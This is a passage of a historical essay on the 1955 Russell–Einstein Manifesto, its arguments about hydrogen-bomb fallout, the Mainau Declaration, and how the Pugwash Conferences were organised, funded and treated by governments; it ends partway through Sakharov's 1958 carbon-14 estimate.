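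The signatories wrote that the public still pictured nuclear war as the destruction of cities, but that the world might recover in a few centuries if everyone in London, New York and Moscow died. They considered fallout a worse danger because nobody knew how far it might spread. The best authorities, they wrote, were unanimous that a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". This was milder than Russell's broadcast, in which he had called extinction "quite likely" and ended by offering a choice between a new paradise and universal death. For the manifesto, he changed the second alternative to "the risk of universal death" and removed a passage predicting the end of animal life.

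If a war would destroy both sides, no military step can bring victory to either, and governments should ask how to prevent the war instead of how to win it. Many people who accepted this much hoped to ban the new weapons and leave other kinds of war possible. The signatories call that hope illusory. Suppose two states have scrapped their hydrogen bombs and then go to war. If one expects the other to rebuild, it must rebuild too or lose, and if it expects the other to keep the promise, rebuilding will win the war. Each therefore has a reason to rebuild whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. (Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.)

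The signatories write that a side that alone rebuilt its bombs would "inevitably be victorious", which seems to conflict with their claim that victory is no longer possible. The two claims are compatible only if victory is impossible when both sides have bombs and certain when only one does. The history of poison gas is some evidence against the prediction that promises not to use the bombs would lapse in war. The main powers in Europe had promised not to use gas first, and they largely kept it off the battlefield from 1939 to 1945, even when Germany was collapsing. But they had also kept large stocks of gas, so fear of reprisal probably restrained them more than the promise did, and states that had destroyed their bombs could not immediately retaliate in kind.

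The signatories argue that a ban on nuclear weapons would not hold, and conclude that mankind must renounce war itself, which would demand "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". They do not propose an institution to enforce this. Russell himself wanted world government, but endorsing it in the text would have lost the signature of Joliot-Curie, whose movement had treated supporters of world government as stooges of American imperialism.

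The Russell–Einstein Manifesto argues for abolishing war, but its closing resolution is surprisingly mild. It urges governments to "acknowledge publicly" that a world war cannot further their purposes, and consequently to settle disputes by peaceful means. It does not call for a treaty, inspections, arms reductions or any surrender of sovereignty. A government could have accepted the resolution and kept all its bombs, since a believer in deterrence also thinks that a world war would be pointless and says so to frighten off an attacker. The resolution also does not cover smaller wars, although the body of the text presents a choice between renouncing war and ending the human race.

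Russell asked for so little because he thought neither side dared to be the first to admit that it could not risk a war. A simultaneous public admission by both would therefore have had some value. But when he cut the neutral commission, he also removed the only means he had suggested of getting both to speak at once.

All three reservations in the printed text concern the argument rather than the resolution. Joliot-Curie qualified the question of whether mankind will renounce war by adding "as a means of settling differences between States". This left room for revolutions and for colonial peoples' wars of independence, which Communist parties supported. He had already complained to Ilya Ehrenburg, a Soviet writer who reported to Moscow, that Russell's corrections introduced pacifist elements. Joliot-Curie also specified that any limits on sovereignty must be "agreed by all and in the interests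 of all". That amounts to a veto for every state, and in 1946 the Soviet Union had refused to give up its own veto over atomic control.

Muller, who came from the other bloc, made the reservation that the text's mention of a general reduction of armaments should mean "a concomitant balanced reduction of all armaments". The Soviet Union had proposed that each great power cut its conventional forces by about a third. Such a cut would reduce armies of 3 million and 1.5 million to 2 million and 1 million, preserving the larger army's two-to-one advantage. Western governments wanted "balanced" cuts that would reduce the Soviet lead. By "concomitant" Muller meant that the cuts had to come together, because the West relied on nuclear weapons to make up for its smaller armies. Russell privately shared this worry. In a typescript of December 1955 that Bone quotes, he called the renunciation of nuclear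 weapons "a very important military gain to the Russians".

### The size of the bombs and the reach of the fallout

The signatories cited "very good authority" that a bomb could be built 2,500 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. If the Hiroshima bomb yielded 15 kilotons, the new one would yield 37.5 megatons. Russell had said 25,000 times in his earlier broadcast, which would be 375 megatons, far more than any bomb ever exploded.

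| Explosion | Yield | Multiple of Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | 15 kilotons | 1 |
| First full-scale hydrogen bomb test, 1952 | about 10 megatons | about 700 |
| Bravo, March 1954 | 15 megatons | 1,000 |
| Bomb described in the manifesto | 37.5 megatons | 2,500 |
| Largest Soviet test, October 1961 | about 50 megatons | about 3,300 |
| Bomb described in "Man's Peril" | 375 megatons | 25,000 |

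McMaster University's editors suggest that the lower figure probably came from the American physicist Ralph Lapp. In May 1954 he had argued that returns would diminish above 50 megatons, which is 2,500 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb if that bomb yielded 20 kilotons. The manifesto's bomb was two and a half times as powerful as any yet tested, but the Soviet Union exceeded it six years later. The figure was therefore a good forecast of what engineers could build, though less useful for predicting which weapons armies would keep, since missiles grew more accurate and most later warheads yielded well under a megaton.

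Lapp's point about diminishing returns follows from geometry. The distance at which blast flattens buildings grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so the area grows with the yield to the power of two-thirds. A bomb 2,500 times as powerful therefore flattens only about 180 times the area (2,500^(2/3) ≈ 184). But fallout from a given design rises roughly in proportion to the yield. This is why the signatories could call the loss of great cities one of the "minor disasters" of such a war.

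The manifesto conflates two kinds of fallout. When a bomb explodes near the ground, it sucks up soil and coral, and the heavier particles fall within hours over a region downwind. Finer particles can rise into the stratosphere and sink over months or years across much of the world, by which time most of their radioactivity has decayed. The manifesto describes particles that "sink gradually" and then says that this dust infected the fishermen on the *Lucky Dragon*, which had sailed into the heavier, faster-falling kind.

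By July 1955 the evidence for local fallout was strong. In February the Atomic Energy Commission had acknowledged that Bravo contaminated about 7,000 square miles so heavily that people there might have needed shelter or evacuation to survive. Hundreds of such explosions could have killed most of the population of Europe or North America and many people in neighbouring neutral countries. Nobody had published a calculation showing that worldwide fallout would kill everyone else. Adrian and others had spoken of this as a possibility, and Russell was right that no one could rule it out from the information then public. But "might quite possibly" overstated the evidence.

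By the end of the century, fallout from all atmospheric tests had given the average person a dose of roughly a thousandth of a sievert. A dose of about four sieverts in a short time kills half of those exposed. If dose is proportional to megatonnage, a war with a hundred times the total yield of those tests would give the average survivor about a tenth of a sievert. People near the targets would receive far more, and cancers would rise everywhere, but the species would survive the radiation. Scientists did not make the case for nuclear winter until the 1980s.

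Russell had issued similar warnings before. In 1936 he opposed war with Germany partly because he expected aerial bombing to destroy civilisation within days, and he later admitted that he had overestimated the danger. Blitz (2000), in *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism*, notes that Russell and Einstein had both signed a manifesto in 1930 predicting that fire, gas and chemicals would annihilate much of the population. Russell's earlier error did not make hydrogen bombs any less dangerous, but it would have been a fair reason to ask him how he had reached his new estimate.

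The signatories also wrote that they had not found that experts' views depended on their politics. Joliot-Curie's case both supports and complicates this. In March 1954 the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said that a new world war would mean the end of world civilisation. His rivals attacked this as too pessimistic about the survival of socialism, and he lost his post early in 1955. When Joliot-Curie told a World Peace Council meeting in Vienna that January that nuclear war could destroy all human life, Moscow sent urgent instructions to make him back down. According to Roberts, he was ready to resign the presidency rather than retract the statement. Joliot-Curie put his scientific judgement above his party, but the incident shows that a government could treat an estimate of nuclear war's effects as a question of loyalty.

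### A common danger, free societies and deterrence

Two of the people Russell quoted in "Man's Peril" were retired British air commanders, Sir John Slessor and Sir Philip Joubert. Slessor had called a world war "general suicide", yet he had helped to put atomic air power at the centre of British strategy, and he told television viewers that these weapons were a reason for real hope. Joubert thought that the hydrogen bomb offered "the chance of perpetual peace". Both men agreed with Russell that a war would be a catastrophe but drew the opposite conclusion about what to do, much as Gordon Dean had done in the American debate of 1949. Russell left both men's names out of the manifesto.

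Russell could reply that he needed agreement on only one point, that neither side would gain from a world war, and that scientists could discuss the rest at a conference. But governments had been arguing over the rest since 1946 for military reasons, which remained even though the species was in danger. Muller's footnote shows that scientists who had just declared that they were speaking as human beings disagreed over the same issues.

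A different objection to the closing appeal, "Remember your humanity, and forget the rest", came from people who thought "the rest" included political freedom. A citizen of a democracy might reasonably fear that if he forgot the difference between his government and Stalin's, he would stop defending his own. Russell took this fear seriously, and said in the broadcast that he would not want to avert war by "an abject submission of the West". The manifesto contains only the weaker admission that most signatories were "not neutral in feeling".

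The best defence of the appeal is that it concerns only the means of a struggle. Russell continued to oppose Communism in public after July 1955, and he argued that neither its friends nor its enemies should promote their cause by war. Parliamentary government would hardly have survived a hydrogen bomb war. Yet Russell had also conceded in the broadcast that a side that announced it would never fight would be "diplomatically at the mercy" of the other, and the manifesto also omits this passage. The appeal was therefore safe for a free society only if both sides took it up. Western readers could press it on their governments through elections and newspapers, but Skobeltsyn needed the party's approval to answer a letter about it.

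Defenders of deterrence could even welcome the manifesto's description of the danger. Winston Churchill, then prime minister, told the House of Commons in March 1955 that safety might prove "the sturdy child of terror". If fear of universal death keeps governments from starting wars, scientists strengthen deterrence by describing that death vividly, and abolishing the bombs would remove the fear. Russell himself partly believed this. In the same typescript of December 1955, he wrote that "we owe the preservation of peace" to nuclear weapons on both sides.

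The manifesto contains an answer to this, although the signatories did not develop it. They wrote that both sides lived in fear of a sudden attack in the style of Pearl Harbor. Fear of retaliation gives a government a reason to hold back, but a government that fears losing its bombers on the ground in a surprise attack has a reason to strike first. This was a serious danger in 1955, when both sides relied mainly on bombers at known airfields. Abolition was only one way to reduce it, and governments later chose to protect their weapons instead.

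### Reception and the Mainau Declaration

Rotblat remembered excellent worldwide coverage, followed by hundreds of letters and cables of support. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* adds that some of the attention was sceptical or openly hostile, including comments from scientists who had declined to sign. The BBC, which had broadcast Russell in December, grew more wary of letting him speak on such subjects. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton, an admirer, offered to pay for the conference of scientists that the signatories wanted, which led to the 1957 meeting at Pugwash.

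None of the great powers adopted the resolution. The leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met in Geneva nine days after the press conference, but they had already planned the summit by then. Their foreign ministers met in the autumn to negotiate over Germany and disarmament. Before that meeting, Russell spoke at a London rally organised by the pro-Soviet British Peace Committee, which sent the ministers a message that mentioned the manifesto and echoed much of its spirit. The American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, replied after the talks had failed and blamed the failure on a belligerent speech by the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. Russell reluctantly agreed.

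Dulles answered by discussing Soviet conduct and did not address the survival of the species. He had little need to, since the manifesto proposed nothing he would have had to refuse. Bohr had met Roosevelt in person, and the General Advisory Committee had a legal duty to advise on the hydrogen bomb. Russell's signatories were far better known to the public but had no official through whom to press for a decision.

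On 15 July, six days after Russell's press conference, Hahn and Born's appeal, the Mainau Declaration, appeared at Mainau, an island in Lake Constance, during a meeting of Nobel laureates in nearby Lindau. Hahn had warned on German radio in February that a dictator could encase hydrogen bombs in cobalt and doom the civilised world, including his own country, to death by radiation. The declaration had 18 signatories at first and eventually 52. Born and Muller signed both appeals, and their names appear on the signed original of the declaration in Archivportal-D's *Mainauer Kundgebung (Mainau Statement)* (1955).

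The manifesto and the Mainau Declaration reach a similar conclusion, but the Mainau laureates appealed more to nations' interest in their own survival. The Max Planck Society's *Science's appeal against war* quotes their warning that a nation which engages in total war "signals its own destruction and imperils the whole world", and that nations must renounce force as a final resort or "cease to exist". A minister who cared only about his own country could follow this reasoning without first thinking of himself as a member of a biological species, as the manifesto asks its readers to do.

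The Mainau signatories also addressed the case for deterrence. In the passage that Environmental History's *This Day in History* reproduces, they conceded that fear of nuclear weapons might be preserving peace at the time, but they thought it a delusion to believe that fear could prevent war for long, because "fear and tension have often engendered wars". This concession made their argument harder to dismiss than Russell's, although they too did not estimate how long deterrence might last.

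Hahn and Born had kept known Communists off their list, partly on the advice of Infeld, the only signatory of Russell's text from the Soviet bloc. Infeld had told Born that an appeal from Western scholars alone would be of the greatest importance. Excluding Communists protected the Mainau Declaration from the charge of serving Soviet propaganda, but it also left the text without any show of agreement across the Cold War divide. Blitz judges that the declaration had less impact than Russell's text for this reason and because it lacked Einstein's name. Russell signed the declaration the following January, and told the organisers he was disappointed that nobody from the other side of the Iron Curtain had signed.

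## How the Pugwash Conferences worked and how governments treated them

### The meeting of July 1957

Russell and his co-signatories had called for a conference of scientists, but it took two years to arrange one. The organisers first planned to meet in New Delhi, with Nehru's support, and had already sent out invitations for December 1956 when the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising persuaded Russell to cancel. They then took up Eaton's offer, which he had made within days of the manifesto on condition that the scientists met at Pugwash, his birthplace. (The shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis had made a similar offer, but wanted them to meet in Monte Carlo.)

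Officially, twenty-two participants from ten countries, including China and Poland, met at Eaton's lodge in July 1957. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, count four Soviet scientists among them. According to Rotblat, about 70 percent were physicists. He had thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement. Burhop, who had acted for Joliot-Curie over the manifesto, also attended, but he, Russell and Rotblat agreed to leave him off the official list so that the meeting would look less left-wing.

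The participants divided into three committees, following an agenda that Rotblat and Rabinowitch had worked out by 1955. The committee on the hazards of nuclear energy estimated that the bomb tests of the previous six years would cause about 100,000 extra cases of leukaemia and bone cancer over the next thirty years. The estimate depended on the unproven assumption that even tiny doses of radiation cause cancer in proportion to their size. Still, scientists from both blocs had agreed on it while British and American officials were playing down the danger of fallout. The committee on the responsibilities of scientists produced eleven statements of common belief, which Rabinowitch drafted.

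The third committee had the hardest subject, the control of nuclear weapons. The participants agreed that nations should abolish war, not merely limit its weapons. They also called for an end to the arms race, a system of arms control and a suspension of bomb tests. But they did not settle who would inspect whom or in what order the two sides would give up their weapons, the same questions on which negotiations had failed in 1946. Two years later, at a conference in Baden, near Vienna, the Americans and Soviets argued heatedly about the stalled official talks on a test ban and accused each other of bad faith.

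### Invitations, privacy and national groups

The participants at Pugwash set up a Continuing Committee to organise further meetings. Its first five members were Russell, Rotblat, Powell, Rabinowitch and Skobeltsyn, the Soviet physicist who had needed the party's approval to answer Russell's letter in 1955. The committee grew to nine in 1958, with three members each from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. From 1962 it reserved seats for eastern Europe, western Europe, and India or Japan. Rotblat ran its London office until 1973.

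Rotblat and Rabinowitch asked a small number of British and American scientists what kind of meeting they wanted. Few chose large gatherings that would issue resolutions to the world. The rest split about evenly between small meetings where scientists would clarify their own thinking and even smaller ones meant to influence governments on immediate problems. When the committee first met, in December 1957, Szilard pressed for meetings aimed at governments and Rabinowitch for meetings among scientists. After two days of argument, it decided to hold both. The conferences that grew out of the manifesto Russell had read to a hall full of reporters were thus mainly for fellow scientists and officials.

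The committee decided who could attend, usually on the recommendation of people it already knew. Participants represented only themselves, at least in theory. Reporters could not attend, and participants could use what they heard but could not reveal who had said it. Under these rules, a Soviet physicist could try out an idea without committing Moscow, an American adviser could explore it without authority from Washington, and either government could later disown the conversation.

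A typical conference lasted three to five days, and participants discussed papers they had received in advance. From 1961 they also split into working groups on particular problems. The organisers set aside small rooms for unplanned meetings and arranged dinners, concerts and walks, because people often spoke more freely there than across a conference table. At the end, the conference usually issued a general statement. Participants with contacts in government went home and reported what they had learned, and the committee also sent the proceedings to heads of government.

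Pugwash had no formal members. Anyone who had attended a conference could call themselves a "Pugwashite" but had no right to a second invitation. Few women took part in the early decades. National groups raised money, proposed participants and ran their own studies, and each had to send an annual report and a contribution to London. Kraft and Sachse argue that the informality was carefully managed and that the Continuing Committee held most of the power.

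The conferences grew quickly. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, put attendance at 175 in London in 1962, eight times the number at the first meeting. Pugwash had ten national groups by then. By 1967 it had 22, and some 430 scientists had attended at least one conference. The twentieth-anniversary meeting, in Munich in 1977, drew 223 participants from 47 countries.

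### The Vienna Declaration

The third conference, in September 1958, produced the Vienna Declaration, the closest thing Pugwash has to a founding charter. The participants met at Kitzbühel in the Austrian Alps and then moved to Vienna, where they issued the declaration and nearly 10,000 people came to hear Russell and nine other scientists speak. The declaration began with the need to end war and the arms race, described the effects of a world war and further bomb tests, and ended with the duties of scientists. Thousands of scientists in other countries later endorsed it.

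The declaration kept the manifesto's aim of abolishing war but was more cautious about how to achieve it. It said that large cuts in weapons would have to wait for a climate of mutual trust, which did not yet exist. A government that relied on deterrence could accept this much more easily than a demand to disarm at once. The delay also gave scientists a role, because they claimed to be unusually good at creating trust. According to the declaration, scientists of different nations easily found common ground, and this understanding was "an excellent instrument for bridging the gap between nations".

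Kraft and Sachse call such claims myths, though useful ones. The organisers knew that scientists could not fully set aside their national loyalties, and delegates regularly defended their own governments' positions. But the belief that they belonged to one profession helped bring scientists to the meetings and kept them coming back after quarrels. That belief had a real basis in technical matters, since a Soviet and an American physicist could check each other's arithmetic on fallout, but their training gave them no special insight into whether West Berlin was worth the risk of a nuclear war.

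Not all scientists thought they should be involved in Pugwash. The historian Paul Rubinson, in his chapter of Kraft and Sachse, describes a survey in which Rotblat asked British scientists why so few had answered an earlier questionnaire about the conferences. Forty-eight percent favoured Pugwash, 27 percent opposed it and the rest were indifferent. More than a sixth had not replied the first time because they did not want to be involved in anything political.

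### The break with Cyrus Eaton

Eaton paid for the first, second and fifth conferences, and gave $10,000 of the $24,000 that the Americans raised for travel to the third. His staff's help was almost as valuable as his money. At the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Quebec, his assistant Betty Royon and her helpers processed nearly 1,000 pages and worked through the night to have each day's record ready by morning. Rotblat blamed the poor results at Baden partly on the lack of such organisation.

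Eaton had also been holding his own meetings at Pugwash since 1955, for college presidents, diplomats and other thinkers, and newspapers called these "Pugwash conferences" too. He saw the scientists' meetings as part of the same effort to prevent a war that could annihilate humanity, and he talked about them constantly. On American television in May 1958 he praised the scientists and compared the FBI to the Gestapo. That September he visited Khrushchev in Moscow and wrote a front-page article for *Pravda*, and his trip received more attention in the United States than the Vienna conference. A year later he urged the Continuing Committee to immediately endorse Khrushchev's proposal for universal disarmament. Rabinowitch refused, arguing that scientists from both blocs would keep meeting only if they did not take sides in public.

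In 1960 the Soviet government awarded Eaton the Lenin Peace Prize, and the Ford Foundation turned down a request for money partly because it found Pugwash too political. The American committee members, Rabinowitch, Harrison Brown and Bentley Glass, then declared in a published letter that scientists alone had planned and directed the conferences and that Eaton would attend only as a guest. They also wanted to drop the name Pugwash. The Soviet members thought the Americans were exaggerating the problem, and Alexander Topchiev, a chemist who represented the Soviet Academy of Sciences, warned against even discussing the name at that year's Moscow conference. In 1962 the scientists settled on "Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs", which each national group could shorten as it liked.

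Eaton and the scientists agreed about the danger to humanity but disagreed about how to get a government to act on it. Eaton thought statesmen were failing and prominent people should say so loudly. Rabinowitch thought loud criticism of Washington would make officials there stop listening to the scientists, and he was probably right about Washington in 1960. But his letter oversimplified the history, because the private sessions in a relaxed setting, which Pugwash scientists later regarded as their own method, closely followed the pattern of meetings Eaton had held before 1957.

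### The American group's budgets

Losing Eaton made it harder for Pugwash to raise money. Kraft and Sachse include figures from the papers of Bernard Feld, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who led the American group through much of the 1960s.

| Date | Finances of the American group |
|---|---|
| September 1962 | $35,805 in hand |
| 1963 | $50,000 needed for the year, by its own estimate |
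| 1964 | $21,000 in income, with all but $500 spent |
| October 1965 | $12,418 in hand and $5,000 expected, against $26,450 in coming expenses |
| March 1966 | $45,000 in hand |

Between April 1963 and May 1964 the group spent about $11,000 of its $17,666 on travel fares, including $6,300 for one conference in Udaipur, India. It also owed the London office a yearly contribution, but in 1964 it could send only $3,900 of the $8,000 it had hoped to. In 1963 Feld and his colleagues approached about thirty foundations, and at least 22 refused. Participants helped with small gifts, such as $25 from the physicist Freeman Dyson. The Ford Foundation became a substantial supporter in 1965, at one point giving about $20,000 a year.

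American foundations could also put pressure on the group. In 1960 Ford Foundation representatives apparently told the Americans that a grant would depend on replacing Rabinowitch with someone more "reliable", though the money for that conference came through without the change. In 1967 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had secretly financed many private American organisations. Feld checked the list of foundations that had served as fronts and was relieved to find that they had turned Pugwash down. He joked that the agency must have considered the group "either too unreliable or too ineffectual for support".

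### Party control of the communist delegations

In communist countries the state chose the delegates, briefed them and questioned them when they returned. This violated the rule that scientists came as individuals, but it also made Soviet delegates worth talking to. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength". A centralised government gives outsiders few ways to influence it, but someone it trusts can reach the top quickly. Topchiev and Skobeltsyn had direct links to the Soviet leadership, whereas Rotblat and Rabinowitch lacked such links to their own governments and had to rely on better-connected colleagues.

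Some Soviet delegates seem to have valued the conferences for their own sake. In 1960 Moscow was planning a world congress on disarmament, and Topchiev formally asked the Continuing Committee to send delegates. Rotblat objected that joining such an obvious propaganda exercise would discredit Pugwash in the West, and the committee declined. Rotblat recalled that Topchiev took him aside afterwards and thanked him warmly for opposing the proposal. The only evidence for this conversation is Rotblat's account, published four decades later, long after Topchiev's death. The committee's refusal is supported by other evidence, and it shows that Soviet members could be turned down.

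Czechoslovak scientists had to satisfy both Moscow and their own Communist Party, which followed Moscow's line on Pugwash. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), reviewing recent research in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, conclude that this control ruled out independent participation. Rubinson, drawing on the Czech historian Doubravka Olšáková, credits them with a little more freedom. The two judgements are compatible if scientists could influence what they said in a working group but not whether they attended or what their delegation stood for.

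The Chinese government could end its scientists' participation. The physicist Zhou Peiyuan attended the first conference, and a Chinese delegation went to Moscow in 1960, but no more came until 1985. In those 25 years China broke with the Soviet Union, tested its first atomic and hydrogen bombs and went through the Cultural Revolution. Members of the Continuing Committee kept trying to restore contact. In the mid-1960s the MIT biophysicist Alexander Rich tried to open a channel through Ghana with the help of the British chemist Dorothy Hodgkin, who had friends in Ghana and China. The organisers were willing to hold talks without the Pugwash name, but Chinese scientists could not attend without their government's consent.

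### Suspicion and access in Washington

Western governments had less control over who attended, but they still interfered with the conferences. In 1958 American officials delayed a visa for the French scientist Michel Magat until it was too late for him to attend a scientific meeting in Vermont. They had refused him one in 1952, and he suspected that his pacifist activities were the reason. He warned Rabinowitch that Pugwash might have trouble meeting in the United States.

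In May 1961 the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee, under Thomas Dodd of Connecticut, published a staff study of the conferences. It portrayed communist delegates as bound by inflexible dogma and there to serve "Soviet imperialism", and Western scientists as unable to compete with them. Much of the study concerned Eaton, although the American members had publicly broken with him the year before. Rubinson found that its evidence came largely from favourable coverage of Pugwash in left-wing publications. Such coverage does not establish that communists ran the conferences.

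The study had little immediate effect, because the Kennedy administration had already brought participants into government. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who had attended the 1958 and 1960 conferences, became Kennedy's science adviser in 1961. He later wrote that the Soviet scientists he had met through Pugwash were very important to him in that job. Eisenhower's adviser George Kistiakowsky had been much less enthusiastic, telling Rabinowitch in 1960 that he was "not at all sure about the value of these conferences". Kennedy sent the conferences messages of greeting. At times the American participants cultivated their ties to the White House. This made them more interesting to Soviet scientists, who wanted to understand the US government's thinking.

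But officials worried that such people might look like negotiators. As Evangelista and colleagues note, the State Department in the early 1960s barred scientists on the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's advisory board from using Pugwash for separate talks with Soviet colleagues. The department briefed American participants discreetly but sent no official representative, so that it could disown the results. In 1963 the British Foreign Office asked the Americans who was going to the Dubrovnik conference and whether they planned to plant any official views there.

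Relations worsened after the 1964 conference at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia. The Continuing Committee announced that one working group had unanimously opposed the multilateral force, an American plan for NATO countries to share control of nuclear weapons. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's senior expert on the Soviet Union, complained to Feld of "a one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies". Frank Long, an American participant, conceded that the statement was rather hard on the American position. Glass replied that Soviet delegates had not tricked anyone and that officials were overestimating domestic support for the plan.

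President Lyndon Johnson's staff had already refused Wiesner's request for a greeting to Karlovy Vary. A State Department official had advised that it might hurt the president in an election year because of criticism in Congress. Johnson greatly feared looking soft on communism, and once said that an accusation from Dodd would destroy him. At the next conference, in Venice in 1965, Feld took a more "establishment" line than he would have liked because he thought Washington was treating the meeting as a test. Thompson still found the statements too critical of the United States, and warned that the government might lose sympathy with such meetings.

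The physicist Alvin Weinberg urged Feld to take these complaints seriously. He thought Pugwash was most useful when the State Department could use it to sound out ideas that were not yet official policy. This was a form of absorption in which the government used a forum rather than a proposal. Officials valued the conferences, which scientists had created to protect the species, for what they added to American diplomacy.

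### The charge that Pugwash was a communist front

A front organisation appears independent while a party or government secretly controls it. Dodd's suspicion that Pugwash was one had some basis in its origins. Joliot-Curie had suggested the idea of a conference, and his World Federation of Scientific Workers kept Khrushchev informed about the project. Powell and Burhop were also senior figures in the federation. Both Pugwash and the Soviet government called for nuclear disarmament in these years, though for different reasons.

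The finances do not fit the charge very well. Eaton held pro-Soviet opinions, but he was a rich capitalist spending his own money, and after 1960 the American group lived mainly on American foundations and small gifts. Around 1964 the Soviet Academy contributed $3,000 in Western currency to the London office and a credit of 5,000 roubles, most of which the office could not use. In the 1960s the host country's national academy paid for each conference, so the Soviet Academy paid in Moscow, as Western academies did elsewhere.

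The committee's decisions are better evidence than its finances. It refused to endorse Khrushchev's disarmament plan or to join his congress. The statements on NATO and Vietnam pleased Moscow. Foy Kohler, another American diplomat, recognised that the Americans saw one of them as "bacon" for Soviet delegates to take home. But Western participants often held these opinions themselves, and by the late 1960s many American scientists opposed the Vietnam War without any Soviet encouragement.

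Evangelista had access to the Moscow archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Foreign Ministry and the Communist Party's Central Committee. He particularly valued a 1972 report in which Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, tried to justify continued government support. The report alone does little to show that Pugwash was not a Soviet front, since the head of a front would also have had to defend his budget. But Soviet hardliners were meanwhile accusing Pugwash of serving Western imperialism, which suggests that its value was disputed in Moscow too.

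Archival research supports a narrower charge than Dodd's, that the Soviet state controlled its delegation and hoped to use the conferences for its own ends. Kraft and Sachse add that the Western leaders of Pugwash understood and accepted this, because delegates whom Moscow did not trust could not have carried anything back to it. Both sides expected intelligence officers to take an interest in the meetings, but the archives cannot show how much spying went on, because the organisers avoided putting sensitive matters on paper and the KGB's records are mostly closed.

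### The price of access

The organisers avoided mass protest so that officials would keep listening, and they soon lost Russell, their most famous founder, as a result. In 1960 he left the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, a British protest movement, to form the Committee of 100, which practised civil disobedience. Rabinowitch thought that Pugwash had become "much too tame" for him. By 1967 Rich worried that Russell's mock trial of President Johnson over Vietnam would make it harder to get letters of recommendation from senators. The Continuing Committee also came to see Pauling and Szilard as troublesome, and both drifted away.

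American officials had implied that the group would find more favour in Washington if it restrained its Soviet colleagues, but its moderation never really went that far. Rubinson concludes that the group gave up influence to keep its independence. It may not have had much influence in those years anyway. Richard Garwin, a physicist who took part for many years, wrote in 1967 that the conferences had "accomplished almost nothing", although he added that they had educated some very important people.

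Privacy also had drawbacks. Citizens whose survival was at stake could not hear the discussions or choose who spoke for them. Hobson and Corry's objection that nobody is entitled to speak for "humanity" applies more strongly to a small committee that chooses its own guests than to a manifesto that anyone can read and reject. The organisers' best answer is that a Soviet scientist could not have spoken frankly in front of reporters.

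The most serious moral criticism of Pugwash concerns its response to the Soviet persecution of scientists. In August 1973 forty members of the Soviet Academy signed a letter in *Pravda* condemning Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb turned human rights campaigner. The signers included Skobeltsyn, a founding member of the Continuing Committee. Nikolai Semenov and Nikolai Bogolyubov, whom Rotblat later listed among the Soviet participants who were not afraid to speak their minds, also signed. In January 1980 the government exiled Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky. Critics thought that an organisation which claimed a special bond among scientists should have protested loudly, and that by staying neutral between states it had abandoned colleagues to Soviet persecution. Despite this neutrality, the conference at Nice had called for a complete American withdrawal from Vietnam.

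Defenders of Pugwash replied that its purpose was to prevent nuclear war, which would kill dissidents along with everyone else, and that a public campaign might have made Moscow withdraw its delegates. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when many official contacts had stopped. Participants could still protest as individuals, and private requests sometimes worked. Edward Teller, the American physicist best known for his work on the hydrogen bomb, had a mother and sister in Hungary, and they received permission to leave after Szilard talked to Soviet scientists at Lac Beauport in 1958. This was a small favour, because the two women posed no challenge to Soviet rule. Sakharov, who did, remained in Gorky for almost seven years.

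## The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963

### Fallout and the arms race

Sakharov's quarrel with the Soviet leadership had begun over bomb tests, two decades before his exile. In the late 1950s, scientists in many countries wanted governments to stop testing, mainly for two reasons. Fallout harmed people everywhere, including in neutral countries that gained nothing from the bombs. Tests also kept the arms race going, because nuclear powers needed them to perfect new warheads and newcomers needed them to be sure their first designs worked.

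Linus Pauling, who had signed Russell's manifesto, used both arguments in a petition he presented to the United Nations in January 1958. The 9,235 scientists who signed it, 37 of them Nobel laureates, warned that each test exposed people all over the world to more radiation and would lead to more children with serious defects. They also pointed out that only three governments had the bomb, and that an agreement would be harder to reach once others did. The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, which soon afterwards investigated Pugwash, summoned Pauling and demanded the names of the people who had helped him collect signatures, but he refused to give them.

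Most of the public worried about strontium-90, a fission product that behaves chemically like calcium. It falls on grass, passes through cows into milk and settles in growing bones and teeth. From 1959 scientists and volunteers in St. Louis collected children's baby teeth, measured the strontium in them and found more in children born as testing increased. Von Hippel (2025), in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, a talk to a Pugwash meeting in Hiroshima, singles out this survey as a reason the public became engaged. Pauling and Sakharov were more concerned about carbon-14 from the tests, which was harder to detect in teeth because all living things already contain some carbon-14.

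### Sakharov's estimate of the deaths

According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Sakharov wrote his paper on carbon-14 after Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, asked him in 1957 to denounce the American "clean bomb". Edward Teller had told Eisenhower that with more tests the United States could build hydrogen bombs that used almost no fission and so produced almost no fallout. In *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, Sakharov (1958) replied that even a pure fusion bomb releases neutrons, which turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon. His argument applied equally to the Soviet bombs he had helped design.

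His calculation has four steps:

1. A one-megaton explosion releases about 2.25 × 10²⁶ neutrons, whether the energy comes from fission or fusion. Nearly all of them make carbon-14.
2. To avoid having to model how the carbon spreads, Sakharov used the natural carbon-14 that cosmic rays produce. They make about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ atoms a second over the whole Earth, and this steady supply sustains 0.25 decays a second in each gram of ordinary carbon. Dividing the second figure by the first shows that each new atom eventually accounts for 2 × 10⁻²⁰ decays per gram. A megaton therefore causes about 4.5 million decays in every gram of carbon, spread over thousands of years.
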